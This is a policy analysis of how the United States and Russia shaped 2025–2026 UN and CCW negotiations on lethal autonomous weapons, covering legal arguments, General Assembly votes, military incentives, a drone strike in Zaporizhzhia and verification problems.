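A blinding laser has one purpose that is easy to describe, and armies could give it up while keeping all their other lasers, but autonomy is a feature of many different weapons, including guns that protect ships and their crews. This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC doesn't propose that. Of the ICRC's proposals, the prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people is most like the laser protocol, because it would cover a defined class and leave other autonomous weapons available.

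The CCW's amended protocol on mines is a better precedent for the clause on reliability. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The United States and Russia are both parties to the protocol. Russia's 2025 claim that reliability has no general relation to law is hard to reconcile with a treaty that limits a weapon's failure rate.

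A mine's self-destruct mechanism is much easier to test than software that must recognise trucks in rain, smoke and traffic, so states could not simply copy these figures for autonomous weapons. Neither precedent obliges states to make new law on these weapons, and they were free to refuse the laser ban too. But once governments accept that general and specific rules can coexist, they cannot justify rejecting specific rules only by saying that the general ones apply. They also have to explain why these particular rules would be unnecessary or harmful.

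### Where the legal argument falls short

The legal argument explains much of what the two governments did. If they believe that human control is not a legal rule, they have reason to oppose words such as "must" and any text that treats control as a separate standard. The argument also explains their preference for humanitarian law alone and, less directly, the removal of ethics. Washington had made the same argument well before the final session, so it did not invent the argument as an excuse.

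The claim that existing law already covers these weapons does not explain why so much had to be removed from the text. On 3 September the US delegate told the group that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly label anything that was not one, according to the United Nations transcript. Two days earlier, he had said he would have preferred a longer list of measures that support compliance, from which states could choose. Traceability could have stayed on such a list as good practice. Perhaps the delegates ran out of time to find the right label, or the two governments feared that other states would later treat even a voluntary measure as an obligation.

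Existing law also does not explain the timing of the US shift. According to Le Poidevin, the US position hardened over the six months before the session, but humanitarian law did not change in that period.

On 1 September South Korea said it shared the American view that the practical measures were examples that need not apply in every case. Two days later it was ready to accept the chair's draft unchanged, including the clauses on predictability, reliability and traceability that the United States and Russia wanted to remove. A government could therefore hold much the same legal view as the United States and still accept these safeguards.

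## Had Washington and Moscow been on the same side before, and what changed by 2026?

The United States and Russia had both opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons since at least 2018. The news site ynet called their cooperation in September 2026 "surprising", and Lenta.ru found the similarity of their positions "unexpected", but diplomats who had attended the earlier talks had less reason for surprise. The two governments had disagreed on other issues, including whether campaigners could stay in the room and whether voluntary rules were worth having. They also voted on opposite sides at the UN General Assembly in 2023 and 2024. The United States first joined Russia in voting against a resolution on these weapons in November 2025, ten months before the deletions in Geneva.

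### Shared opposition to a treaty, 2018–2022

In August 2018, about two dozen countries in the expert group, including Austria, Brazil and China, wanted a legally binding ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. France and Germany preferred a political declaration that people must keep control over deadly force. A small group of countries, including the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, rejected both ideas, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2018) for the Arms Control Association. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, told the meeting that it was "premature" to negotiate a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct or anything similar. The expert group needed consensus, so it could recommend only that the talks continue.

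Klare inferred that the United States took its position partly because it generally disliked agreements that limit its freedom of action, and partly because senior officials wanted to stay ahead of China and Russia in military technology. If he was right, rivalry with Russia was one reason the United States took the same side as Russia.

At the 2019 talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia both repeatedly rejected any mention of "human control" in the final report, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*. Russia also argued that it was "premature" to discuss the dangers of these weapons before anybody had produced them. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* adds that Russia alone objected to language about what the talks might lead to, such as a framework of rules for the weapons.

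Both accounts come from campaigners for a treaty. The claim about "human control" also needs some care in Russia's case, because Russia's 2018 working paper had already used the idea. Russia may have objected mainly to including the term in an agreed report, where it could become a common standard.

By the Review Conference of December 2021, Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president, and the United States now supported the kind of voluntary rules that Dorosin had called premature three years earlier. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that the United States and Russia both rejected a binding agreement and advocated a "code of conduct" instead. Russia's support for a code is hard to reconcile with its behaviour that year, because Klare also reports that Russia and other opponents stopped the expert group from submitting a report on its discussions.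 The conference gave the group ten more days of talks in 2022.

The July 2022 session ended much as the September 2026 session would. The first draft of the group's report contained details on human control and the elements of a possible agreement, and most delegations supported it. According to Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022), a "tiny handful of states" would not accept these details, so the group deleted them on the last day. The final version listed the types of proposals states had discussed, affirmed humanitarian law and briefly acknowledged ethical perspectives.

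Compared with the outcome in 2022, the 2026 report was a success for supporters of regulation. It still required control and human judgment, whereas in 2022 the group had removed all its conclusions about what kinds of control are necessary. But the 2026 report did not mention ethics, which the group had mentioned briefly in 2022.

### Disagreements over observers and voluntary rules

The two governments openly disagreed that same evening in July 2022. The meeting had run late, so the chair had to let the interpreters go and move everyone to another room. Russia argued that this made the meeting informal and that non-governmental organisations should leave. The United States sided with Canada, the Netherlands, Pakistan, South Africa and others who wanted the organisations to stay, and the chair let them stay.

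Acheson, who attended for one of these organisations, points out that they had been at many earlier late-night CCW sessions. Their presence mattered because they publish accounts of who objects to what, and much of the record of these talks comes from them. Russia raised similar objections to observers in 2024 and at the start of the last session in 2026. It also wanted the group to meet for only 10 days in 2023, when many others wanted 20.

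The disagreement over voluntary rules became clearer in February 2023, when the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference on military AI in The Hague. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it commit to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and let their own defence personnel audit its data sources and design. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia had not.

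Several of these commitments resemble clauses that the US delegation opposed in Geneva three years later. For Washington, the declaration had three advantages over a CCW text: American officials wrote the first draft, they could proceed without Russian consent, and each government carries out the commitments in its own way.

Russia disliked this approach for its own reasons. In November 2025 its delegate called the series of summits that began in The Hague "non inclusive", according to an automatically generated record, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). This criticism matched Russia's wider complaint about Western standards of "responsible" use.

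The United States also promoted "Draft Articles" on autonomous weapons, which it and several allies had submitted to the expert group in 2023. They would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set out measures for the rest, based on existing humanitarian law. The second Trump administration kept supporting them, and as late as autumn 2025 it still wanted other countries to agree on a text about these weapons, provided it was the American one. In the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), a statement of 23 October, the US delegate thanked Czechia for joining ten other states in endorsing the articles and encouraged more to follow.

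### How the two countries voted in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Members vote first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. No country has a veto, and the resolutions are not binding. The totals below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | Wording at issue |
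|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | An "urgent need" to address concerns about the weapons; a report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | New talks in New York in 2025, open to non-governmental organisations |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | CCW parties should complete their text "with a view to future negotiations" |
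| 2026 | 163 for | No confirmed total | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | A fourth annual resolution on the weapons |

The United States voted in favour on 22 December 2023 and 2 December 2024, according to the roll calls in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The committee's wording for 2023 comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* describes the talks that the 2024 resolution created. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the October 2026 figure of 163, seven higher than the committee's figure a year earlier. But 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour, so the total alone does not show whether the United States voted against again.

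The United States could vote for a report and some extra talks in 2023 and 2024 without wanting a treaty, and it could still oppose binding rules in Geneva, where it had a veto. Russia did not support even the report and talks. In 2024 it voted against ten separate paragraphs as well as the whole resolution, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry. The votes therefore make the two governments look further apart on a treaty than they were, though they did disagree about whether the Assembly should discuss the subject.

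In 2024, several of Washington's allies were more hesitant than it was. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states had voted for the 2023 resolution but abstained on the 2024 one, as did Ukraine. The United States voted for both. India moved the other way, voting against in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in the committee in 2025.

### The American vote changes in November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the United States voted against the resolution in the First Committee, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. All five voted against it again on 1 December, and Burundi joined them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The change therefore came between December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and November 2025, more than nine months into Trump's second term.

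The new text, rather than the new president, might have caused the change in the US vote. The operative request, in paragraph 3 of the United Nations' 2025 draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, anticipated negotiations, and a government opposed to a treaty could object to that. Otherwise the resolution asked for little. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "modest" and regretted that it did not require more consultations like those held in New York that May, which 96 states had attended. The United States had voted for the resolution that set up those talks, but it voted against this one, which set up none and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

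The votes on individual paragraphs help distinguish between these explanations. The United States, Iran and Russia had asked for separate votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the committee held eleven before voting on the whole text. The United Nations roll call shows that the United States voted for at least six of the eleven paragraphs. Russia abstained on five of those six and voted against the other, so the two countries disagreed about much of the text, although both rejected it as a whole.

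The United States and Russia both voted against the paragraph on future negotiations, which passed by 135 votes to 5 with 13 abstentions. Argentina, Belarus and Israel cast the other three votes against it. Japan and South Korea abstained on that paragraph and then voted for the resolution as a whole, and the United States could have done the same. France and the United Kingdom also have powerful militaries, but they voted for the paragraph.

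The final paragraph put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. It passed by 140 votes to 4, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The paragraph did not address human control, reliability or any other property of a weapon. A government that objected only to a treaty had little reason to vote against discussing the subject again. The United States must therefore also have objected to the General Assembly's involvement.

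This fits the US delegate's statement to the same committee two weeks earlier that the expert group was "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". The United States could block any text it disliked in the expert group, but the General Assembly could adopt one over its objections.

### The Trump administration's opposition to UN control over AI

The clearest official explanation of the change concerned a different resolution, on military AI in general, which the First Committee voted on the same day in November 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it. The United States voted against it, although it had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

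In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could be a step towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American soldiers. It said that trying to decide the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. The United States would welcome discussions with other countries, but outside the UN.

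The resolution was mild, considering how strong the statement against it was. The Dutch delegate said that its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, and that the sponsors did not presume any fixed endpoint. The United States objected to what the talks might lead to. Its delegation took a similar view in Geneva the following September, when it resisted clauses in a non-binding report.

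The delegation was explaining its vote on military AI, so applying its explanation to autonomous weapons is an inference, but a reasonable one. The two votes took place on the same day, both reversed an American vote of the previous year, and the statement referred to the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, which connects the two subjects. Klare saw the vote as consistent with Trump's call for the United States to win a "race" to global dominance in AI, and with the technology industry's complaints about international controls. The administration's military policy took a similar direction in June 2026, when the memorandum that ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 also ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

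Taken literally, the statement would have ruled out accepting anything from the expert group, which works under a UN treaty. Yet the United States stayed in the group and joined the consensus on its report. The most likely reason is that it could veto the group's decisions, which let the administration take part without giving the UN the control it feared.

Russia also voted against the military AI resolution, but for nearly opposite reasons. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate complained that the text promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and ignored the views of other states. He repeated Russia's usual objections to human rights law and to an emphasis on risks, and opposed the involvement of academics, companies and campaigners. He suggested that states discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, where he saw no need for extra spending.

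Russia feared rules written by the West, so its delegate wanted to move the discussion to another UN body. The United States feared rules written by the UN and wanted to take the discussion outside it altogether. They also voted differently on the resolution's first paragraph, which referred to the 2024 resolution on the same subject. Russia, which had opposed the 2024 resolution, cast the only vote against the paragraph, while the United States, which had supported that resolution, abstained.

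The two countries did not generally vote together on disarmament either. On 1 December 2025, only the United States and Israel opposed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, and only Russia opposed one on the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia both opposed a demand for human control over AI in nuclear command systems, but so did France and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations. Voting against the same UN text is weak evidence that countries are cooperating.

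### Why the US position hardened again in 2026

A diplomat told Le Poidevin of Reuters in September 2026 that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. That would date the change to about March, when the US delegation refused the term "human control" in the expert group. But the legal objection was older. The United States had resisted the term in 2019, under Trump's first administration, and its representatives had repeated their reasons in March 2025. The vote in New York had also changed four months before the March session. The diplomat probably meant that the delegation was fighting harder over the text, not that it had a new view of the law.

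The timing has drawn attention to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Varella recounts that a few weeks before the March session, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not yet exist.

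The US government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. A few hours later OpenAI, a competitor, announced an agreement for the Pentagon to use its models. But when Varella wrote on 11 March, the US military was still using Anthropic's model Claude in its war with Iran and reportedly intended to continue until it had phased the model out.

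OpenAI's contract, as Varella quotes it, also restricts autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct them independently where law, regulation or its own policy "requires human control". The clause might rule out very little, because the US government does not read Directive 3000.09 or humanitarian law as requiring human control as such. Anthropic's terms had set a limit that did not depend on the Pentagon's own rules.

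Varella writes that the government's hostility to such limits "provides context" for its refusal of "human control" in Geneva. This is her inference, as she cites no US official who made the connection. The two cases are similar, because in both the government refused to let somebody else decide how much human involvement its weapons needed. Amodei had also complained about reliability, which the United States later declined to accept as an international requirement.

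But the American position predated the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was restricting what a customer could do with one product, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. An international standard would have applied to every autonomous weapon, including missile defences and loitering munitions that contain no large language model. At most, the dispute may have made officials in Washington more sensitive to the phrase "human control" while their diplomats were discussing it.

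Varella reports that during the March session, the number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, after a group of African states and others joined. That brought within reach a negotiating conference called by a majority of the CCW's parties.

Until March, the United States could treat the text as a discussion paper that might lead nowhere. After that, any clause it let through was more likely to become the starting point for a treaty, and only one session remained in which to remove it. This would explain why the delegation pressed old objections harder without changing its legal views, and why it asked other governments for support before the Review Conference in November. No American official has confirmed this reasoning. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia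 again opposed firmer commitments at the conference. Russia had the same incentive, but it could not harden its position as much because it had been voting against even non-binding resolutions since 2023.

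## What would strict rules cost the two militaries?

Besides their legal objection to standards of human control, US representatives said such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons make fewer errors than people. In November, an Associated Press reporter described both countries as wanting "a freer hand" to develop these weapons, though neither government used that phrase.

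How much a rule would limit the two militaries depends on what it requires. Making a drone switch itself off after an hour would barely limit it, but if a person must approve every target, a drone without a radio link can't attack at all.

### Why jamming makes onboard target selection valuable

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers it by radio while watching live video from its camera. An enemy can jam either signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency, and a pilot who loses the link entirely cannot see or steer. The link tends to be weakest near the target, because the drone is flying low behind hills or buildings and the enemy places jammers near what they are protecting.

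A drone that finds its own target has no link to jam, and it can fly without transmitting, which makes it harder to detect. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons can also operate where the signal is lost or the risk to soldiers is too high, that they can make up for a shortage of troops, and that cheap ones are expendable.

In an invented example, an army launches 100 piloted drones and jamming cuts off 70 of them. The other 30 hit the right target 80% of the time, which gives 24 hits. The army then launches 100 drones that select their own targets, and these hit the right target only half the time, which gives 50 hits. If the software also steers one drone in ten into the wrong object, the army gets 26 more hits than it did with pilots, but also 10 wrong strikes. A general might accept those wrong strikes for the extra hits,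 but people who live near the targets probably would not.

However, armies don't always need full autonomy to overcome jamming. In the most common use of AI on attack drones in Ukraine, an operator picks the target and machine vision keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. Jamming near the target matters much less once the drone has locked on, and since a person chose the target, the weapon is not autonomous. Fibre-optic cables also prevent jamming, but only as far as the cable reaches. To hit a building, an army can program its location in advance. Onboard target selection is most useful when the link to the operator fails before anybody has seen the target, or when an army has more drones than pilots.

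### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone by itself, according to a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (*NYT*, 2026).

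The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They had examined the wreckage of the drone and of other Molniya drones, a Russian model, that had struck the city.

| What the Ukrainians reported finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A camera, but no antenna for communicating with an operator | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was watching a live picture |
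| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The computer made the targeting decision |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone compared them with its surroundings to stay on course |
| Code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise | The drone picked its final target itself, perhaps the station's propane tanks |

The evidence that nobody steered the drone after launch is stronger than the evidence that its software chose the propane tanks. The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that no operator was involved, but a simple missile flying to a programmed point wouldn't need an operator either. The evidence that the drone selected a target is its code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian experts' description. *New York Times* reporters photographed the Nvidia computers inside two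 other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

The drone may not have reached its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) ("AI-guided Russian drone kills three civilians in attack in Ukraine"), which also summarizes the *New York Times*, says it hit a wall, exploded and scattered fragments across the area. If so, the deaths show that an unreliable weapon can kill people whom neither a commander nor a computer selected, but not how well the software recognised targets.

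The Ukrainians believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the software chose what to hit once the drone got close. The attack is hard to classify under the expert group's definition, which excludes attacks on targets that people have identified. Russia could argue that a person chose the station and the computer only chose where to hit it. But if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way in, the computer was selecting the target.

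Stricter rules might not have saved the three civilians. If a Russian officer deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station full of civilians, the main problem was his decision, which existing law covers. A radio link could have helped only if an operator had wanted to call off the attack.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. The Associated Press reported in November that activists knew of a few cases of armed forces deploying drones that can strike targets independently, but of no widespread use. In September, then, Russia had more reason to protect a promising experiment than a weapon its army already relied on. Russia first proposed its narrow definition of autonomous weapons years before these tests, and may have intended it to keep such options open.

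### American drones and the war with Iran

The Pentagon has spent heavily on drones that need less human attention. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous craft within two years. The military reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. The total overstates spending on autonomous weapons because it includes remotely operated aircraft. Many of the craft also carry cameras or supplies, and others attack only targets that an operator has picked.

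The planned autonomous warfare command suggests that the Pentagon expects to use many more drones. A single pilot can't steer fifty drones at once, so an army that wants to launch thousands must either train thousands of pilots or leave more decisions to software. This gives the United States a reason to avoid a rule that requires an operator for each attack, even where no enemy is jamming radio signals.

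The best-known American use of AI in war is different. According to news reports, AI helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, puts the number of targets struck on the first day at more than 1,000. The two figures measure different things, because planners may have found some of the struck targets without AI and chosen not to strike some that AI suggested. According to media investigations cited by the *Guardian*, the US military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions per hour.

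Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. Stop Killer Robots therefore says autonomous weapons are on the battlefield in Ukraine but describes the American deployments in Iran as "military AI more broadly".

A rule requiring people to check AI-selected targets before a strike would still cover this software. It would apply whether a drone or a crewed bomber made the attack, because it depends on how the army found the target. The United States could have argued that a clause in a report on autonomous weapons didn't cover crewed bombers, but other governments could then have asked why it accepted the principle for one weapon and not the other.

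The number of officers such a rule would require depends on how thorough the check has to be. If an officer needs ten minutes to review each target, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours of work. Finishing in a day would take seven officers on duty at all times, or about 21 in eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 targets per hour, an officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, and ten-minute reviews would take about 167 officers on duty at any moment, or 500 in three shifts. A large military could staff this, though the officers would need training and access to secret intelligence.

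Human review would therefore have been feasible for the American targeting system on the first day in Iran, and would become a serious constraint only at the speed the Pentagon reportedly wants. Adding officers would not make review possible for the Russian drone when it is out of radio contact. Both governments thus had a military reason to oppose a rule requiring human review.

### Which of the deleted clauses were expensive?

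The burden on the militaries explains some of the September deletions much better than others. Reliability requirements could delay a new weapon in wartime, when engineers may want to change its software every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's camouflage and decoys. If each change needed realistic tests, the enemy could change tactics again before the new version was ready. But an army also wants weapons that hit the right target, so it would pay for much of this testing even without the rules.

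Traceability is risky because a drone that stores a record of how it chose a target may crash intact, and the enemy could then recover the record. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its code and learn what the drone looked for. They could use this to disguise real targets or build decoys. Encryption would reduce the risk. Sending the records home before the final approach would also help, but a drone flying in radio silence can't do that.

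The requirement to consider ethics would have placed almost no burden on either military, because an officer could have met it before launch without new equipment or a radio link. Military need alone would have given the two governments little reason to spend time on it. Their legal argument and their fear of giving critics a standard to cite explain its removal better.

### The fear of being the only one restrained

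The United States and Russia could both oppose strict rules even if each would prefer that neither used the riskiest autonomous weapons, because each fears that it would follow the rules while the other broke them. In an article carried by Asia Times, the academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey describe one reason for such a preference. A sensor or computer error could look like an enemy attack, and machines that respond within seconds could turn a crisis into a war before anyone checked whether the attack was real.

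Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, the other becomes less safe and responds in the same way. The numbers in this table are invented and rank the results from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with the American result first.

| | Russia follows strict rules | Russia keeps a free hand |
|---|---|---|
| **United States follows strict rules** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
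| **United States keeps a free hand** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States would follow the rules if it were sure that Russia would too, because 3 is better than 2, but would keep a free hand if it were sure that Russia would cheat, because 1 is better than 0. If it is unsure, the choice depends on *p*, the probability that Russia complies. Following the rules is worth 3*p* on average, and keeping a free hand is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so following the rules is better only if *p* is above one half.

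The more dangerous it is for a government to be the only one restrained, the more it needs to trust the other side. If American officials thought that one-sided restraint could lose them a war, they might rate that outcome at −4 instead of 0. They would then need to be more than 83% sure that Russia would comply, and few American officials would be that confident.

The problem is harder to solve if a government would gain more from cheating than from mutual restraint, say 4 instead of 2. It would then be better off without strict rules, whatever the other side does. Inspections could help only if they exposed cheating quickly enough to take away the gain. The governments refuse strict rules in both this case and the previous one, so outsiders can't tell from the refusal which case applies.

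Some European states recently acted on a similar fear when they withdrew from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia had never joined the treaty, so it barred these states from using a weapon that their most likely enemy could still use.

National controls avoid this problem because a government can relax its own policy as soon as a rival gets ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that Washington prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and this flexibility gives it a strategic reason for that preference. A treaty could offer some of the same protection by taking effect only after certain rivals had joined. The treaty banning nuclear tests has such a condition, and it has never entered into force because several of the named states have not ratified it.

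The dilemma may not describe either government. Russia has said that it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions, and it has not offered to accept them if the United States does. The White House wants the American military to adopt AI faster. Both governments may prefer having no strict rules to having rules that bind every country. If so, a lack of trust is not the main obstacle.

Schwarz and Dorsey add that an enemy's conduct doesn't release a state from its duties under humanitarian law. A government can't defend an indiscriminate attack by pointing out that its rival uses the same weapon. A state that fears one-sided restraint can argue against accepting new duties, but it must still obey the existing ones.

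### Why compliance is hard to check

Autonomy is harder for arms inspectors to check than the number or range of missiles, because much of it is software. Two drones may have the same camera, radio and computer, even though one waits for an operator to approve the target and the other attacks by itself. An army could show inspectors the first version and install the second after they leave.

Inspectors could ask for the code, but no military would want to hand it over, because someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank has a better idea of how to hide one. Even with the code, inspectors would have to check that the drones at the front were running the same version.

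Nobody can estimate the number of autonomous weapons by counting sales of their parts, either. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. The same type of computer also has many civilian uses.

The Zaporizhzhia drone was an unusually easy case because it had no antenna and the Ukrainians had both the wreckage and an unencrypted computer. If it had carried a radio, the wreckage alone might not have shown whether an operator was controlling the drone. The Ukrainians could examine it only because Russia had already launched it.

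Some requirements are easier to test. Inspectors could test whether a munition switches itself off after 40 minutes or stays inside a boundary, although an army might later change those settings. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the weapon's records, and the traceability clause would have supported such checks. A government that opposed strict rules only because it feared cheating would have had a reason to keep the clause, yet the United States and Russia both objected to it. However, a state could falsify its records, and the draft did not require states to show them to foreigners.

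Difficulty with verification does not always keep the two governments out of a weapons treaty, since both joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. But they had less to lose if a rival cheated on that treaty, because blinding lasers are cruel but of limited use, whereas a rival that secretly built thousands of drones immune to jamming might win battles with them.

### Where China enters American reasoning

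China matters more than Russia to American planning for autonomous weapons. When Hicks announced Replicator, she said it was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, its greater number of ships, missiles and people. Cheap autonomous craft would let the United States expand its forces without adding crews. A war in the western Pacific would also involve long distances and heavy jamming, so American drones might spend hours out of contact with their operators.

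Hicks was explaining a weapons programme, not the position in Geneva, so it is an inference that the United States resisted the clauses partly because of China, as Klare had suggested in 2018. The inference is plausible because a rule that made American drones depend on radio links would weaken them most in the kind of war Replicator was designed for.

China's diplomacy complicates this explanation. In September, its delegate told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that China supports the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW, according to the United Nations transcript. In November, Bot Mutiny listed China among the states that had said they supported or were open to a new protocol. If the United States mainly feared that China would stay outside a treaty, it had an opportunity to test whether China would join one.

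American officials may have doubted that such a treaty would restrain China much. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China narrowly described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other characteristics, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn and expand their functions beyond what people expected. A Chinese drone that selected its own targets could fall outside that description if it had an off switch. China could therefore support a ban that did not affect most of its weapons.

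The United States said during the November conference that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had talked that week about the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. American diplomats had refused to accept the term "human control" in March, but other governments could not use a conversation between two presidents to hold the United States to a definition of it.

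### Ukraine needs these drones too

Ukraine has at least as strong a military reason as Russia to want autonomous drones. It has fewer soldiers, faces the same jamming, and is fighting for its survival. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, an analysis by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, as saying, "We strive for full autonomy." Fedorov, who later served as defence minister, has also said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks.

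In November, however, the *Guardian* included Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny. The summary doesn't quote a Ukrainian delegate, and "willing" could mean anything from active support to not objecting. Its groupings are also rough, since it places France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, even though both had joined a call for treaty negotiations in October.

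Ukraine's earlier record is mixed. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, but in September 2026 it defended the predictability clause that Russia and the United States opposed. Its defence of the clause is better evidence than the November report because it comes from a transcript and concerns a specific safeguard. Neither source shows that Ukraine would accept a rule requiring a person to approve every target.

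Military need alone can't explain why a government opposed the September safeguards. Ukraine needed autonomous drones but accepted the clause, and South Korea, which faces a heavily armed neighbour, was ready to accept the whole draft.

Ukraine may have had diplomatic reasons for supporting a protocol. It depends on European weapons and money and hopes to join the European Union. In November 2025 it co-sponsored a CCW working paper by the European Union (2025), which promised full compliance with humanitarian law. Supporting a protocol also carried little immediate risk, because negotiations would take time and Ukraine could decide later whether to join.

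Ukraine could also expect to keep many of its drones under a treaty modelled on the rolling text. That text would have allowed a drone to search for Russian tanks without a radio link, as long as its users could anticipate and limit its effects. For example, they could confine it to a stretch of the front with no civilians and make it disarm itself after an hour. Russia and the United States could have kept similar drones on the same terms.

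## Did the two governments act together, and how far did they agree?

No published account documents a joint plan between Washington and Moscow for the September session or the Review Conference in November. The evidence is consistent with two governments pursuing similar aims for their own reasons and sometimes discussing wording. November is the better test of how far they agreed, because by then both delegations had to take positions on who could speak, how long the next talks should last, and whether to negotiate at all.

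### The evidence from September

The main evidence for coordination is timing. In September both delegations publicly asked to delete the same paragraph, and two days later several clauses that both had criticised were removed during the closed talks.

Either delegation could have predicted the other's requests, because both had raised these objections before. Neither needed the other's help, because one objection is enough to stop a text in the CCW. Two governments with similar objections could therefore have produced much the same report without discussing it beforehand.

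Their contributions also differed in ways that a joint plan would probably have removed. The United States offered replacement wording on reliability, while Russia offered only to help define the disputed terms.

The United States asked at least six countries to back its position, but Le Poidevin did not name them. The request would be good evidence of coordination if Russia was one of them. It seems more likely that they were American allies, which would mean Washington was building support elsewhere.

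The two delegations probably did have some contact. Diplomats who spend a day revising the same paragraphs usually talk to each other, even when their governments are rivals and without instructions from their capitals. Each government also benefited from the other's objections, coordinated or not, because neither had to take the blame alone.

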